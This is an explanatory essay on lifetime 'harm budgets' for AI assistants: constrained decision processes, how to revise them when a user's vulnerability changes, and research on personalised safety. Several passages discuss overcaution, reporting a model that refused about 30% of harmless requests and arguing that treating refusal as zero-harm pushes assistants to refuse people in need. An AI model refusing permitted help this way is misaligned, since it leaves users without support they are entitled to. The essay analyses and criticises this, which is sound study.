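# Revising an AI agent's harm budget when the user's vulnerability or circumstances change

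## What is a harm budget, and what does revising one mean?

A harm budget is a cap on the total harm that an AI agent may do to one person over all their dealings. The agent measures the harm or risk of harm from each action, however small, in agreed units and adds it to a running total. The *remaining budget* is the cap minus that total. The idea combines decision theory, which has long studied how to do as well as possible while keeping a running total under a limit, with radiation safety rules, which limit the dose a worker accumulates over a period.

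A budget of this kind may run for years, and the person's situation will change in that time. Changing the budget in response is called *re-baselining*. For example, Hanna, an invented user, starts using an AI assistant at 16 for homework and for advice about quarrels with friends. At 18 she legally becomes an adult. In her twenties she trains as a nurse, and questions about opioid doses that would have been alarming from a schoolgirl become part of her job. At 29 her marriage ends, she stops sleeping, and she asks the assistant some of those questions again. Suppose her budget started at 100 units and the assistant has charged 70 of them by now. It is unclear whether the remaining 30 are still the right number, or whether they still mean what they meant when she was 16.

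### A limit on a running total

The standard model for such a limit is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, credit to Altman's work of 1999. In this model an agent acts in steps. At step t it is in a state sₜ and takes an action aₜ. The action earns a reward r(sₜ, aₜ) and incurs a cost c(sₜ, aₜ), which is never negative, and chance then decides the next state, with probabilities that depend on the present state and the action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those for which

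E[ c(s₀, a₀) + c(s₁, a₁) + c(s₂, a₂) + … ] ≤ B

where E stands for the average over everything chance might do, and B is the limit.

For Hanna, the state is whatever the assistant knows at that moment, including the conversation so far, her age, and what she has said about her work. An action is a reply or something the assistant does for her, such as sending a message. The reward is how useful the action is to her, and the cost is its expected harm. Unusually, the step count t never resets to zero, even when Hanna closes one conversation and opens another a month later. In *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Tomashevskiy (2026) uses Cₜ for the sum of all costs before step t and Rₜ = B − Cₜ for the remaining budget.

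Applying the model over a lifetime forces some choices that matter less in a short task. One is whether to limit average harm, as the E in the formula does. A limit on the average gives any one person little protection. A policy that does no harm to half of its users and 200 units of harm to the other half meets an average limit of 100, even though half the users suffer twice that amount. Wachi and colleagues distinguish this kind of limit from a stricter one, which requires the total to stay below B with probability 1, and from limits that apply to each step separately. A harm budget meant to protect Hanna, and not just the average user, has to use the stricter limit on the total.

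Another choice is whether later costs count for less. Many versions of the CMDP multiply the cost at step t by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ at 0.99 per conversation, harm in Hanna's three-hundredth conversation would count at about 5% of its size. That is hard to defend, because harm to her at 29 is no smaller for coming later. A lifetime budget should therefore leave costs undiscounted, as in Tomashevskiy's model, which discounts only rewards.

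The unknown length of the relationship is a harder problem. Tomashevskiy sets the allowance for the next step by dividing the remaining budget by the number of steps left, then multiplying the result by a factor between 0 and 1 that falls when conditions look risky. With 30 units and 300 steps left, the allowance is 0.1 units if the factor is 1, or 0.05 if it is one half. In simulated driving, where the risky conditions were dense or fast-changing traffic, the average collision rate fell from 0.082 to 0.007. A driving episode has a known length, but nobody knows how many more times Hanna will open the assistant, so the number of steps left would be a guess.

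### What exists already

No published method or deployed product appears to keep a harm budget for one person over a lifetime. The budgets AI researchers use cover much shorter periods. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) applies the CMDP to text and treats each word fragment as an action, so the cost budget covers the writing of one response. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) sets a limit on how many optional questions an agent may ask the user in a conversation, and the system refuses any more. Questions that policy requires, such as identity checks, do not count toward the limit.

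The concept closest to a harm budget is a limit on the chance of harm that depends on the user. Picano and Niyato (2026), in *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI*, model a person's relationship with a chatbot in five stages, from using it as a tool to letting it displace human relationships. How fast someone moves through the stages depends on the chatbot's replies and the person's susceptibility. Before each reply, the system checks that at least one way of continuing the conversation would keep the chance of reaching the last stage within the next eight turns below a tolerance, such as 5%, under each of several models of that user. In simulated 30-turn conversations, 2.67% of users reached the last stage with one version of the system, compared with 67.67% with a policy built to resemble deployed chatbots.

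Unlike a harm budget, this approach carries forward the current state of the relationship but no record of past harm. If Hanna slid up the ladder and came down again, the planner would treat her much as it had before, whereas a budget would still count the slide. The tolerance also resets at every turn. A system that used its full 5% tolerance in each of 100 successive eight-turn stretches would have more than a 99% chance of causing the harm at least once. The simulated planner stayed far below its tolerance, but the rule doesn't cap the lifetime probability of harm.

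Deployed safeguards resemble a harm budget even less. Picano and Niyato describe content filters, reminders and usage limits as mostly working turn by turn and applying the same criteria to everyone. When a product does respond to a change in the user, it switches protections, for instance by moving an account out of its teenage settings or by showing a crisis line. So there is no record of how a lifetime budget performs in use. Evidence on how to revise one has to come from constrained decision theory, products that switch protections, and older systems with cumulative limits.

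### Why cap the total

Suppose the assistant may do at most 1 unit of harm per answer, and Hanna gets 40 answers a week. The limit then permits 2,080 units a year. Keeping the total under 100 units over ten years would require a limit of about 0.005 units per answer, which would rule out many frank answers about medicine, money or sex that do far more good than harm. A cap on total harm lets the assistant give some of those answers while still limiting how much harm accumulates.

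The arithmetic matters only if small harms from AI add up. Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, distinguish the harm one bad reply can do from harm that emerges over many turns or long use, where a reviewer may find no fault in any single reply. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, give an example that would fit Hanna at 16. Someone keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the distress, offers a plausible interpretation and breaks no rule, and over many sessions the assistant learns which interpretations the user accepts. Li and colleagues present this as a scenario to investigate and do not claim that repeated use is harmful in itself.

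*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 114 conversations that 110 adults had with the companion services Character.AI and Replika. At least one sign of emotional overreliance, such as deferring to the chatbot on important judgments, appeared in 63.2% of the conversations but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. Visible harm appeared in 10.5% of the conversations, so the signs often occurred without it, and recurring or compounding patterns were a better reason for concern than isolated signs. A filter that checks each message separately would detect very little of this. The study offers little evidence about use over years, because the median user in the larger group from which the conversations came contributed 47 turns.

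The best causal evidence comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), which randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a chatbot that ranged from cold to strongly relationship-seeking. They talked to it every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference was 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and faster for the relationship-seeking ones, although the last week, when people were about to lose daily access, accounted for the rise. Someone who judged the chatbots on a first conversation would have overestimated how engaging people would continue to find the relationship-seeking versions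 and missed the rise in sadness. The trial found growing attachment and no discernible benefit to psychological or social health after a month of use, which falls short of demonstrated injury.

Four-week trials are also typical of the field. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) surveys the social and emotional, cognitive, epistemic and clinical risks of prolonged use, and the controlled trials it describes last three to twelve weeks. A budget meant to run from age 16 to 29 therefore relies on extrapolating from weeks to years. That extrapolation seems to justify wanting some limit on the total but to give little basis for choosing its size.

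A more theoretical worry is that a budget adds up costs, but real harm may not be additive. Li and colleagues point out that repetition can make a claim more credible, that the same replies may have different effects in a different order, and that a later reply can undo an earlier mistake. The CMDP can account for the first two points because the cost depends on the state, which can include the history. The tenth reassurance can then have a higher cost than the first, but the agent must know the history. The third point fits less well because costs in the standard model are never negative. A good conversation can't reduce the total, so a budget will overstate the lasting harm to someone whom the assistant first misled and later corrected.

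A harm budget needs a limit on single actions as well as a cap on the total. Tomashevskiy notes that a driving policy can stay within its overall budget and still produce a short burst of dangerous behaviour. Similarly, an assistant with 30 units left must not be free to use all 30 on Hanna in one night.

### Vulnerability

How much harm an action does depends partly on whom it affects. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, defines a vulnerable customer in its *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* (2021) as someone who, because of personal circumstances, is especially susceptible to harm, particularly when a firm does not take appropriate care. The FCA treats vulnerability as a spectrum that everyone is on. Four factors increase a person's vulnerability: poor health, life events such as bereavement or divorce, low resilience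 to shocks, and low capability, for instance with money or digital tools.

Two features of this account also apply to AI. First, vulnerability changes with time. It may last for a hospital stay or for years of unemployment, and it may end. The FCA estimated that 46% of British adults had some characteristic of vulnerability in February 2020 and 53% in October, after the pandemic had arrived. Second, vulnerability depends on the subject at hand, so the FCA tells firms to ask what a customer may be vulnerable *to*, and to avoid using "vulnerable" as a label when they deal with customers.

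Bioethicists have reached a similar view. In *Identifying and evaluating layers of vulnerability*, Luna (2018) rejects fixed lists of vulnerable groups and describes vulnerability as layers. *Investigating assumptions of vulnerability* includes a passage in which Luna says a person can gain or lose these layers one at a time. *Situational vulnerability within mental healthcare* defines a layer as a disposition to suffer harm in a specific context, and a "trigger" as whatever turns that disposition into actual harm.

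Hanna's history is easier to describe in layers. At 16 she has a layer of vulnerability because of her age. Her nursing course later removes a layer for questions about drugs, but not for questions about mortgages. Her divorce then adds a layer that also affects questions about drugs, where her training had made her safer. At 29 she is both a vulnerable user and an expert one, so neither label is enough by itself.

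A harm budget can represent all this with a *vulnerability weight*, w, which multiplies the amount of the budget an action uses. It starts at 1. An answer that would ordinarily use 1 unit uses w units when her situation calls for it, and w may differ between topics, such as drugs and mortgages, and from year to year. The weights should depend on how much the harm differs between people and situations, which has to be measured.

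### Three things that "revising the budget" can mean

"Revising a harm budget" can mean three different things. An operator might change the budget itself, raising or lowering the total harm allowed over the relationship. It might keep that total but revalue the charges already made, which changes how much of the budget remains. Or it might leave both alone and change the weight given to future actions, so that each one uses more or less of the budget. The operator could use any of these changes to halve the number of 1-unit answers about drugs that Hanna can still receive in her crisis.

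| What changes | Budget | Charged so far | Remaining | Cost of one such answer | Answers left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 70 | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| The budget | 85 | 70 | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| The remaining budget | 100 | 85 | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| The cost of future actions | 100 | 70 | 30 | 2 | 15 |

Hanna could not tell that night, from questions about drugs alone, whether the agent had a smaller budget or remainder or was giving drugs a higher weight. A question about her tax return would help her tell, because a smaller budget or remainder leaves less for every subject, while a higher weight can apply only to drugs.

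The three changes also have different effects once the crisis ends. Suppose she received ten such answers during it. With the higher weight, she has used 20 of her 30 units, and the remaining 10 allow ten more answers once the weight returns to 1. With either of the other two changes, she has used 10 of 15 units and has five answers left. If the operator then restores the 15 units it took away, she has 20, the same as if those ten answers had been given outside a crisis. Only the higher weight counts those ten answers as more harmful than usual while letting later ones count as normal.

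The changes also differ in what they imply. If the operator raises the charges from 70 to 85, it is claiming that the assistant did Hanna more harm over thirteen years than it thought at the time. That might be true if the crisis has exposed a fragility that was there all along, but it is false if her marriage simply ended last month. Lowering the budget to 85 changes the promise made to her at the start about how much harm she would have to put up with in all, and leaves the record of past harm as it was. Changing the weight alters neither the promise nor the record, and commits the operator only to a view about what an answer will do to her now. A rule for revision has to specify which of these is right for a given change in a person's life.

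## How much does a person's situation change the harm done?

A vulnerability weight above 1 makes sense only if an answer that does little harm to most people can do more harm to others, or more harm to the same person in a bad year than in a good one. Otherwise, the assistant can deduct the same amount from the harm budget for an answer to Hanna at 29 as at 16, and no change in her circumstances requires a revision.

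### The same answer for different people

Most of the evidence compares people with one another. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) put 48 questions about health and personal finance to three leading models of the time, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The questions, such as how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan, drew on Reddit posts but left out all personal details. People with postgraduate degrees and experience in healthcare or financial advice invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability, and described each with 14 facts such as income, debts, health and family. An AI judge, OpenAI's o3, scored the same answers with and without a client's profile, on a scale from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe).

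| Average safety score, range over the three models | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 5.0–5.1 | 5.1–5.4 | 4.0–4.5 | 2.8–3.0 |
| Finance | 4.6–5.0 | 5.4–5.8 | 4.4–4.9 | 2.9–3.2 |

Scores for the most vulnerable clients fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") with every model and in both subjects. Scores for the least vulnerable clients rose slightly, which suggests that a weight should sometimes be below 1.

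One of the invented clients is a 17-year-old who has recently regained weight after anorexia. The answer to the weight-loss question includes advice to weigh yourself once or twice a week, measure your waist and eat less. That is ordinary advice for most adults, but such tracking can trigger a relapse in someone like her, and the answer mentions disordered eating only at the end. In a second case, a delivery driver with expensive credit card debt asks what to do with a small inheritance. Kempermann and colleagues object to the advice to put it in a savings account, where it earns far less than the debt costs him. This case is less convincing because the next step in the same answer is to pay off high-interest debt, so he comes to harm only if he stops reading or gets lost in the jargon.

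Real users might supply some of the missing facts themselves. In a second study, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the client to each question. They used either the facts professionals considered most relevant to safe advice or those regular chatbot users said they would likely mention. The choice made no significant difference, since the two lists largely overlapped. With five facts, the average gap between the judge's two scores for high-vulnerability clients shrank from about 1.8 points to 0.8 in finance, and from more than 2 points to about 1.4 in health. So people who describe themselves in a sentence or two get safer advice, but much of the extra risk remains.

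The direction of these results is more trustworthy than their size. The judge's instructions allowed it to subtract a point for highly vulnerable clients and add one for clients with strong resources, so as much as half of the two-point drop could come from the instructions. Kempermann and colleagues did not check the scores against expert judgment, and the clients were invented, so there were no real outcomes to observe. A fall from 5 to 3 on such a scale also does not translate into a multiple of harm, so it cannot give a value for w.

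### Real users and other tests

In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) repeated the comparison with real people. They paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete chat histories. For 5,657 health conversations, they could build a profile from what the user had revealed in earlier chats. A different AI judge, using nearly the same scoring instructions, rated 29.3% of these conversations as high-risk (a score of 3 or less) without the profile and 44.9% with it. About a quarter of the conversations rated low-risk without the profile were rated high-risk with it.

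The effect depended heavily on the topic. The share of advice rated high-risk rose most for fitness and lifestyle, from 28–38%, depending on the country, to 55–68%. In one case, ChatGPT had recommended heavy lifting to a user with a history of surgery on the small intestine. The share rose less for questions about symptoms and existing conditions, which the judge had already flagged often. This supports a separate weight for each topic over a single weight per person.

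Roy Chowdhury and Garimella kept the rule that let the judge adjust by a point, but they also looked at the component scores, which the rule doesn't cover. With the profile, the judge rated the likelihood of harm 0.55 to 0.73 points higher and its severity 0.32 to 0.39 points higher. The rule therefore can't explain the whole effect, although the judge had been told to look for vulnerabilities before giving these scores, which may have primed it. The study has no health outcomes, but it suggests that a person's situation affects how likely advice is to hurt them more than how badly it hurts them.

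Benchmarks of personalised safety usually test whether a model acts on a user profile it has been given. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on requests that are dangerous only for a certain kind of user, such as an order for beer from someone who is pregnant. On average the models refused 18.6% of them. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused 63.8%, but it also refused about 30% of requests that were harmless for the user making them. Those models are long out of date. Among newer benchmarks, *CASTLE* (2026) compares answers to students with and without personal context and finds scenarios where the context makes answers significantly safer. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) covers the opposite problem, where remembered details make a harmful request look legitimate. For example, Hanna's years of nursing questions could make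 her question about opioids at 29 seem to be about work when it may no longer be.

Vulnerable users may also get worse answers. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), chatbots behaved in more concerning ways with simulated users who had a mental health vulnerability than in control conversations. The difference depended on what the user wanted. Simulated users with obsessive-compulsive disorder generally got less concerning replies, except when they sought dependence on the chatbot or planned something risky. A worse reply already counts as more harm when the weight w is 1, so an operator who estimated w from all the extra harm that vulnerable users suffer would count part of that harm twice.

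Some evidence points the other way. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared 31 more vulnerable chatbot users with 47 less vulnerable ones over three weeks and found no significant difference in how strongly they said the daily sessions affected them socially. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, and a social effect is not necessarily harmful. But its evidence comes from real people reporting on themselves rather than from AI judges.

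### The same person at different times

Re-baselining depends on comparing the same person at two times, such as Hanna at 28 and at 29. No study appears to have followed real users through a crisis, reaching adulthood or gaining a qualification and measured whether the same answers became more or less harmful to them.

The closest evidence comes from a simulation. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) built artificial users from the chat histories of 22 people and ran each through 60 sessions with an assistant that had a memory. At session 30 they introduced a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety. In sessions about the crisis, 7.4% of the assistant's advice was premature, for instance because it urged long-term plans on someone who still needed immediate support. The rate was 2.3% in matched calm stretches of the same conversations, and it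 was lower in those stretches for all 22 users. Plainly bad advice was rare, at 1.8% of sessions, but omissions were common. When the user did not bring the crisis up again, between 59% and 83% of sessions, depending on the type of crisis, lacked support that clinicians expected, such as following up. The crisis changed which advice was suitable, and the assistant did not fully adapt, but a simulation can't show whether this would have harmed anyone.

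Studies of real people over time have other gaps. Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Her*, had 102 adults talk to role-play companions for a week and then stop for a week. Those who started with few signs of depression, loneliness or social anxiety stayed fairly stable. The more vulnerable groups felt short-term relief, and some had worse depressive symptoms after they stopped. But the researchers sorted participants into groups on the first day, so the study does not show what happens when someone moves from one group to another. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 439 Character.AI users about a year apart and links sustained companionship to lower well-being, but it did not separately examine people whose circumstances had changed.

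*Can I Trust My Body?* (2026) covers a longer period but only one person, its first author, who recorded how he used ChatGPT around his panic attacks from May 2023 to July 2026. ChatGPT's models, memory and safety behaviour changed during that time. Anyone who tries to measure Hanna's weight from her own history will have the same difficulty, because the assistant will have changed too.

### Worse than what?

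The safety scores also rate an answer's risk without comparing it with what would have happened otherwise, and a harm budget needs that comparison. The girl recovering from anorexia might have found the same diet plan with a search engine a minute later. In that case the assistant's answer made her hardly any worse off, however unsuitable it was.

On the most widely accepted philosophical account, an action harms someone if she would have been better off, on balance, had it not happened. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a formula. In simplified form, the expected harm of an action is

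E[ max(0, U_default − U_actual) ]

where U_actual is how well off the person is after the action, and U_default is how well off she would have been if the agent had taken some default action instead. The maximum means that a benefit in one case can't cancel a harm in another. It also keeps the cost from going below zero, as the CMDP requires.

Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rate is 80% with either treatment, but only the second does harm. Half of the patients it kills would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1 deaths per patient.

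Someone has to choose the default. Richens and colleagues suggest a placebo for judging a medicine, and standard clinical practice for judging a doctor's negligence. An AI assistant could have at least three defaults: a refusal, no conversation at all, or an answer that goes well. In ordinary times the choice may hardly matter. Suppose Hanna, who is 27, asks the assistant late one evening to talk through a quarrel, and it refuses. She rings her sister instead, and by morning she is as well off as she would have been with an answer, say 80 on a scale of 100. The refusal did no harm compared with any of the three defaults.

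At 29, in the middle of her divorce, she asks again, and this time she has nobody to call. Without any conversation, she would be at 45 by morning. A refusal would leave her at 40, because it would feel like another rejection. An answer has a 90% chance of leaving her at 50 and a 10% chance of leaving her at 20. The average is 47, so answering is the better choice. Whether the budget reflects this depends on the default.

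| Default in the crisis | Expected cost of answering | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal (40) | 2 | 0 |
| No conversation (45) | 2.5 | 5 |
| An answer that goes well (50) | 3 | 10 |

If refusal is the default, refusing counts as zero harm by definition, and a vulnerability weight can't correct this because any multiple of zero is zero. Raising w to 2 for the crisis would raise the harm counted for answering from 2 to 4 and leave refusal at 0. A weight meant to protect Hanna would therefore push an assistant with little budget left towards refusing, which is worse for her. With either of the other defaults, answering still counts as less harmful than refusing at any weight. In and colleagues use refusal as the default in their benchmark, because they count a refusal of a risky request as the safe response.

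The numbers are invented, but there is some evidence that refusals can hurt people in distress. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) calls this "abrupt refusal secondary harm" but proposes it as a concept and does not measure it. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 32 people who use chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, and interviewed 16 of them. One professional expected a depressed person to read a refusal as "even the AI doesn't want to help me". But the average ratings of refusals were near the middle of a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, even though the examples came mostly from complaints. Ratings were better for the long term than for the short term. One user was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help and later thought it had been right, but he lived ten minutes from a hospital. Whether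 a refusal harms someone seems to depend a good deal on what other help they can get.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) compares the outcome with a default level of well-being, which the modeller sets directly, instead of using a default action. If the operator kept that level at 80, Hanna's ordinary state, even the best answer in the crisis would leave her 30 below it. The assistant would not automatically be to blame for this, because on this account the action must also have caused the worse outcome, and the assistant did not cause the divorce. But the operator would still have to decide whether to lower the level when her life gets worse.

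The choice of default also determines whether the budget covers omissions. If the default is no conversation, a reply that does nothing for Hanna uses none of the budget, and the same would be true of many of the sessions in which Min and colleagues found no follow-up after a crisis. If the default is what a competent clinician would do, the help the assistant left out counts against the budget. The operator needs to choose the default before estimating a weight, because the weight only multiplies the harm measured against that default.

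## What does an old budget require if the person has not changed?

Any revision of Hanna's budget is a departure from what the old budget would have required if she had not changed, so the unchanged case comes first. Suppose she reaches 29 without a divorce or a crisis, and the assistant has charged 70 of her 100 units. Subtraction leaves 30, but decision theorists have disagreed about whether the assistant should keep to its original plan or plan afresh that day, with a limit of 100 and no regard for the past. The two approaches would lead it to act differently.

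### The same choice from two starting points

Without a limit, the two assistants would agree. According to Bellman's principle of optimality, a basic result about step-by-step decisions, a policy that is best from the starting state is also best from every state it can lead to, so an agent that stops halfway and plans again has no reason to change course. Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) gives an example in which the principle fails when there is a limit, and *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) works through that example.

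The process starts in state x. With 50% probability it enters a region where the agent has no choices, earns nothing and spends 20% of the time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches state y, where the agent makes its only decision. Option a earns $10 a step and leads to bad states at most 5% of the time. Option b earns $20 a step and leads to bad states 10% of the time. The expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5%.

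For an agent that starts at x, option b gives an expected share of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, which is over the limit, so the agent must plan to choose a. For an agent that starts at y, option b gives a share of only 0.1, so the agent can choose b and earn twice as much. The right choice therefore depends on where the agent started, even though the state, the options and the limit are the same.

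Chong and colleagues resolve the conflict by changing the limit at y. If f is the share of bad states after y, the original limit requires

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × f ≤ 0.125

so f can be at most 0.05. That rules out option b at y, and the original policy is then optimal from there too. They describe the other 0.075 of the allowance as "spent" on the way from x to y, and prove that an optimal policy generally stays optimal at later states if the limit changes in this way.

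### Harm that happened and harm that might have

"Spent" is misleading because nothing bad need have happened between x and y. The allowance was set aside for a branch that the process did not enter. Multiplying Haviv's numbers by 800 gives a version for Hanna with a limit of 100 units. Suppose that when she was 16 there was an even chance that she would move abroad alone and suffer 160 units of harm whatever the assistant did. If she stayed, she would suffer 40 units in total if the assistant was guarded and 80 if it was frank. The average over both futures would be 100 with guarded answers and 120 with frank ones, so the assistant had to plan on being guarded. Hanna stayed, and frank answers would have kept her total harm to 80, but the assistant must still be guarded because the harm she would have suffered abroad counts against the limit.

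Haviv thought the agent should obviously choose b at y and blamed the form of the limit. Chong and colleagues connect this objection to the mathematician Alexander Shapiro's principle that a decision should not depend on scenarios the agent already knows cannot happen. The property at stake is called time consistency. In *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, Chow and Pavone (2015) call a plan time consistent if the decisions it prescribes at the start are still optimal when the agent solves the problem again at each later step.

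A limit on an expected value can also be far too loose. In another example from Chong and colleagues, someone with a small chance of winning the lottery wants to keep the expected frequency of being broke before retirement below 0.3. If the chance of winning is below 1 in 11, the best plan under that limit lets a winner squander everything, because winners barely affect the average. A limit on average harm could leave an unusual user just as unprotected.

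Limiting the spread of outcomes can be worse still. Chow and Pavone describe a problem in which the first step has a cost of 0 or 10, with equal probability, and the second normally has a cost of 10. The total is then 10 or 20, with a variance of 25. If the limit on variance is below 25, the agent has to incur a cost of 20 in the second step whenever the first cost was 0, so that the total is always 20. In the same way, an operator that limited differences in harm between users could give an assistant a reason to harm those who had so far been harmed less.

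Haviv proposed limiting the cost on each path that can occur, with probability 1, instead of the average over paths. Ross and Varadarajan's *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* (1989) had already compared the two kinds of limit and found that they allow different policies in many problems. With a limit on each path, the lottery winner may no longer squander everything. The decision can still depend on circumstances, but only on those that occurred. In a variant of the example, only the winner may buy a yacht, because the loser cannot afford one.

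This remedy fails in Haviv's own example. Half the time the process enters the region where 20% of states are bad, so no policy meets a limit of 12.5% on every path. Chong and colleagues reply that a limit should apply only to what the agent's decisions affect, so they drop it for the region where the agent has no choices. Option b then becomes acceptable at y from either starting point. A harm budget can do the same by counting only counterfactual harm, measured against something else the assistant could have done. Hanna's 160 units abroad would then not count against the budget, because she would have suffered them anyway.

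The 70 units on Hanna's record are different because they come from answers the assistant chose to give her. It could have changed those answers at the time, and the budget was a promise about their total. If the assistant ignored those units and planned with a limit of 100 again, it could expose her to 170 units in all, and if it did so every year, there would be no cap on the total. For someone who has not changed, the budget therefore requires *carry-over*, the rule that leaves the budget and the vulnerability weight as they were, so Hanna has 30 units left.

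Even a cap on each person's total limits only the harm that the assistant counts. If the assistant counts each answer's expected harm at the time it answers, an unlucky user can end up worse off than the total suggests.

### Making the remainder part of the state

A policy that looks only at Hanna's present situation can't apply carry-over, because the same question may call for one answer when 30 units are left and another when 2 are left. The standard solution is to add the remaining budget to the state. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, did this for agents that learn by trial and error. Without discounting, and with Rₜ for the remaining budget before step t, their rule is

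R₀ = B, and Rₜ₊₁ = Rₜ − c(sₜ, aₜ)

The new remainder is the old remainder minus the harm done. Harm is never negative, so the total stays within B exactly when the remainder never falls below zero. Sootla and colleagues treat a negative remainder as infinitely bad, and prove that if the resulting problem has an optimal policy that avoids this outcome, the policy meets the original limit with probability 1. Bellman's principle also holds again, so an assistant that plans afresh from "Hanna at 29, with 30 units left" has no reason to depart from the plan it made when she was 16.

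If later harm counts for less, the rule also divides the remaining budget by the discount factor γ, so an unused budget grows. With γ at 0.99 per conversation, 30 units would become about 60 after 70 harmless conversations. This is another reason not to discount a lifetime budget.

Sootla and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots. In a task that required balancing a double pendulum, methods that applied the safety limit to the average across runs learned to favour performance from some starting positions and safety from others, so some runs went well over the limit even though the average was acceptable. When Sootla and colleagues hid the remainder from their own agent, it became too cautious, left much of the budget unused and did the task worse. An assistant without access to Hanna's remainder might likewise refuse questions that the remaining budget would allow.

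A more recent experiment, in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026), measured how often a limit on average cost fails. It trained a simulated car to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, with a cost budget of 25 per episode. One version limited the average cost. Two others limited the expected excess over the budget, so that an episode under budget could not offset one over it.

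| What the training limited | Average cost | Episodes over budget | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost, one policy for many budgets | 24.4 | 36.4% | 34.0 |
| Excess over budget, one policy for many budgets | 11.0 | 9.4% | 33.3 |
| Excess over budget, separate policy for this budget | 2.9 | 0.7% | 30.1 |

The first version met its limit on average but went over budget in more than a third of episodes, and those episodes had an average cost of 46. Limiting the excess prevented most of these failures and reduced reward by about 2%. But 9.4% of episodes still went over budget, and the policy used for many budgets exceeded this one much more often than the policy trained for it alone.

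When outcomes are uncertain, exact subtraction can fail because an action may fit the remaining budget on average but lead to a state where even the most careful continuation would cause more harm than the budget allows. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) avoids this with a softer rule. The new budget is the lowest expected harm from the next state, plus the amount by which the old budget exceeded the lowest expected harm after the action. Suppose 30 units remain, and a harmless action is equally likely to lead to a state with at least 10 more units of harm or one with at least 40. The lowest expected harm is 25, which leaves 5 to spare, so the new budget is 15 in the first state and 45 in the second.

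The agent can then always continue within its new budget, and the expected total stays within the limit. But in the bad case Hanna's charges could reach 70 + 45 = 115, so the rule no longer caps the harm to one person. Whether an assistant needs the softer rule depends on the default against which the operator measures harm. If the default is refusal, refusing adds no charge and the assistant can always stay within 30 units, although it may do so by refusing Hanna when she needs help.

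An operator could also limit the average harm per conversation over time, which would avoid guessing how long the relationship will last. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) adds to the state a running total of how far the agent has gone over or under its allowed rate. With the paper's algorithm, the total excess grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so the average excess shrinks towards zero. But such a limit doesn't cap lifetime harm, and an agent that stays under the rate for years can exceed it later.

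### Following a changed number

Once the remaining budget is part of the state, an agent that has learned to act with many different remaining budgets can respond to a new one without retraining. Sootla and colleagues trained policies with a budget of 60 and ran them with budgets of 40 and 80. The policies performed about as well as ones trained for those budgets, although some runs went over the limit. Training on budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100 kept runs within the limit more reliably. A policy that tracks its remaining budget can also handle a change partway through a run, because with 15 of 30 units left, it acts the same whether the assistant used the other 15 or the operator removed them.

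*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints* (2023) plans ahead for each new budget instead of adding budgets to the state, which increases the data and computation needed for training. In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Moeini, Kwon and colleagues trained agents that adapt to unfamiliar tasks by reading the record of their own earlier attempts. With a larger budget the agents took more risks and earned more reward, and nearly all episodes stayed within the budget. The agents carry their experience from one episode to the next, but their budget resets each time. A lifetime harm budget must carry over too. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a separate check that compares each possible action with the remaining budget and blocks or discourages those likely to exceed it later.

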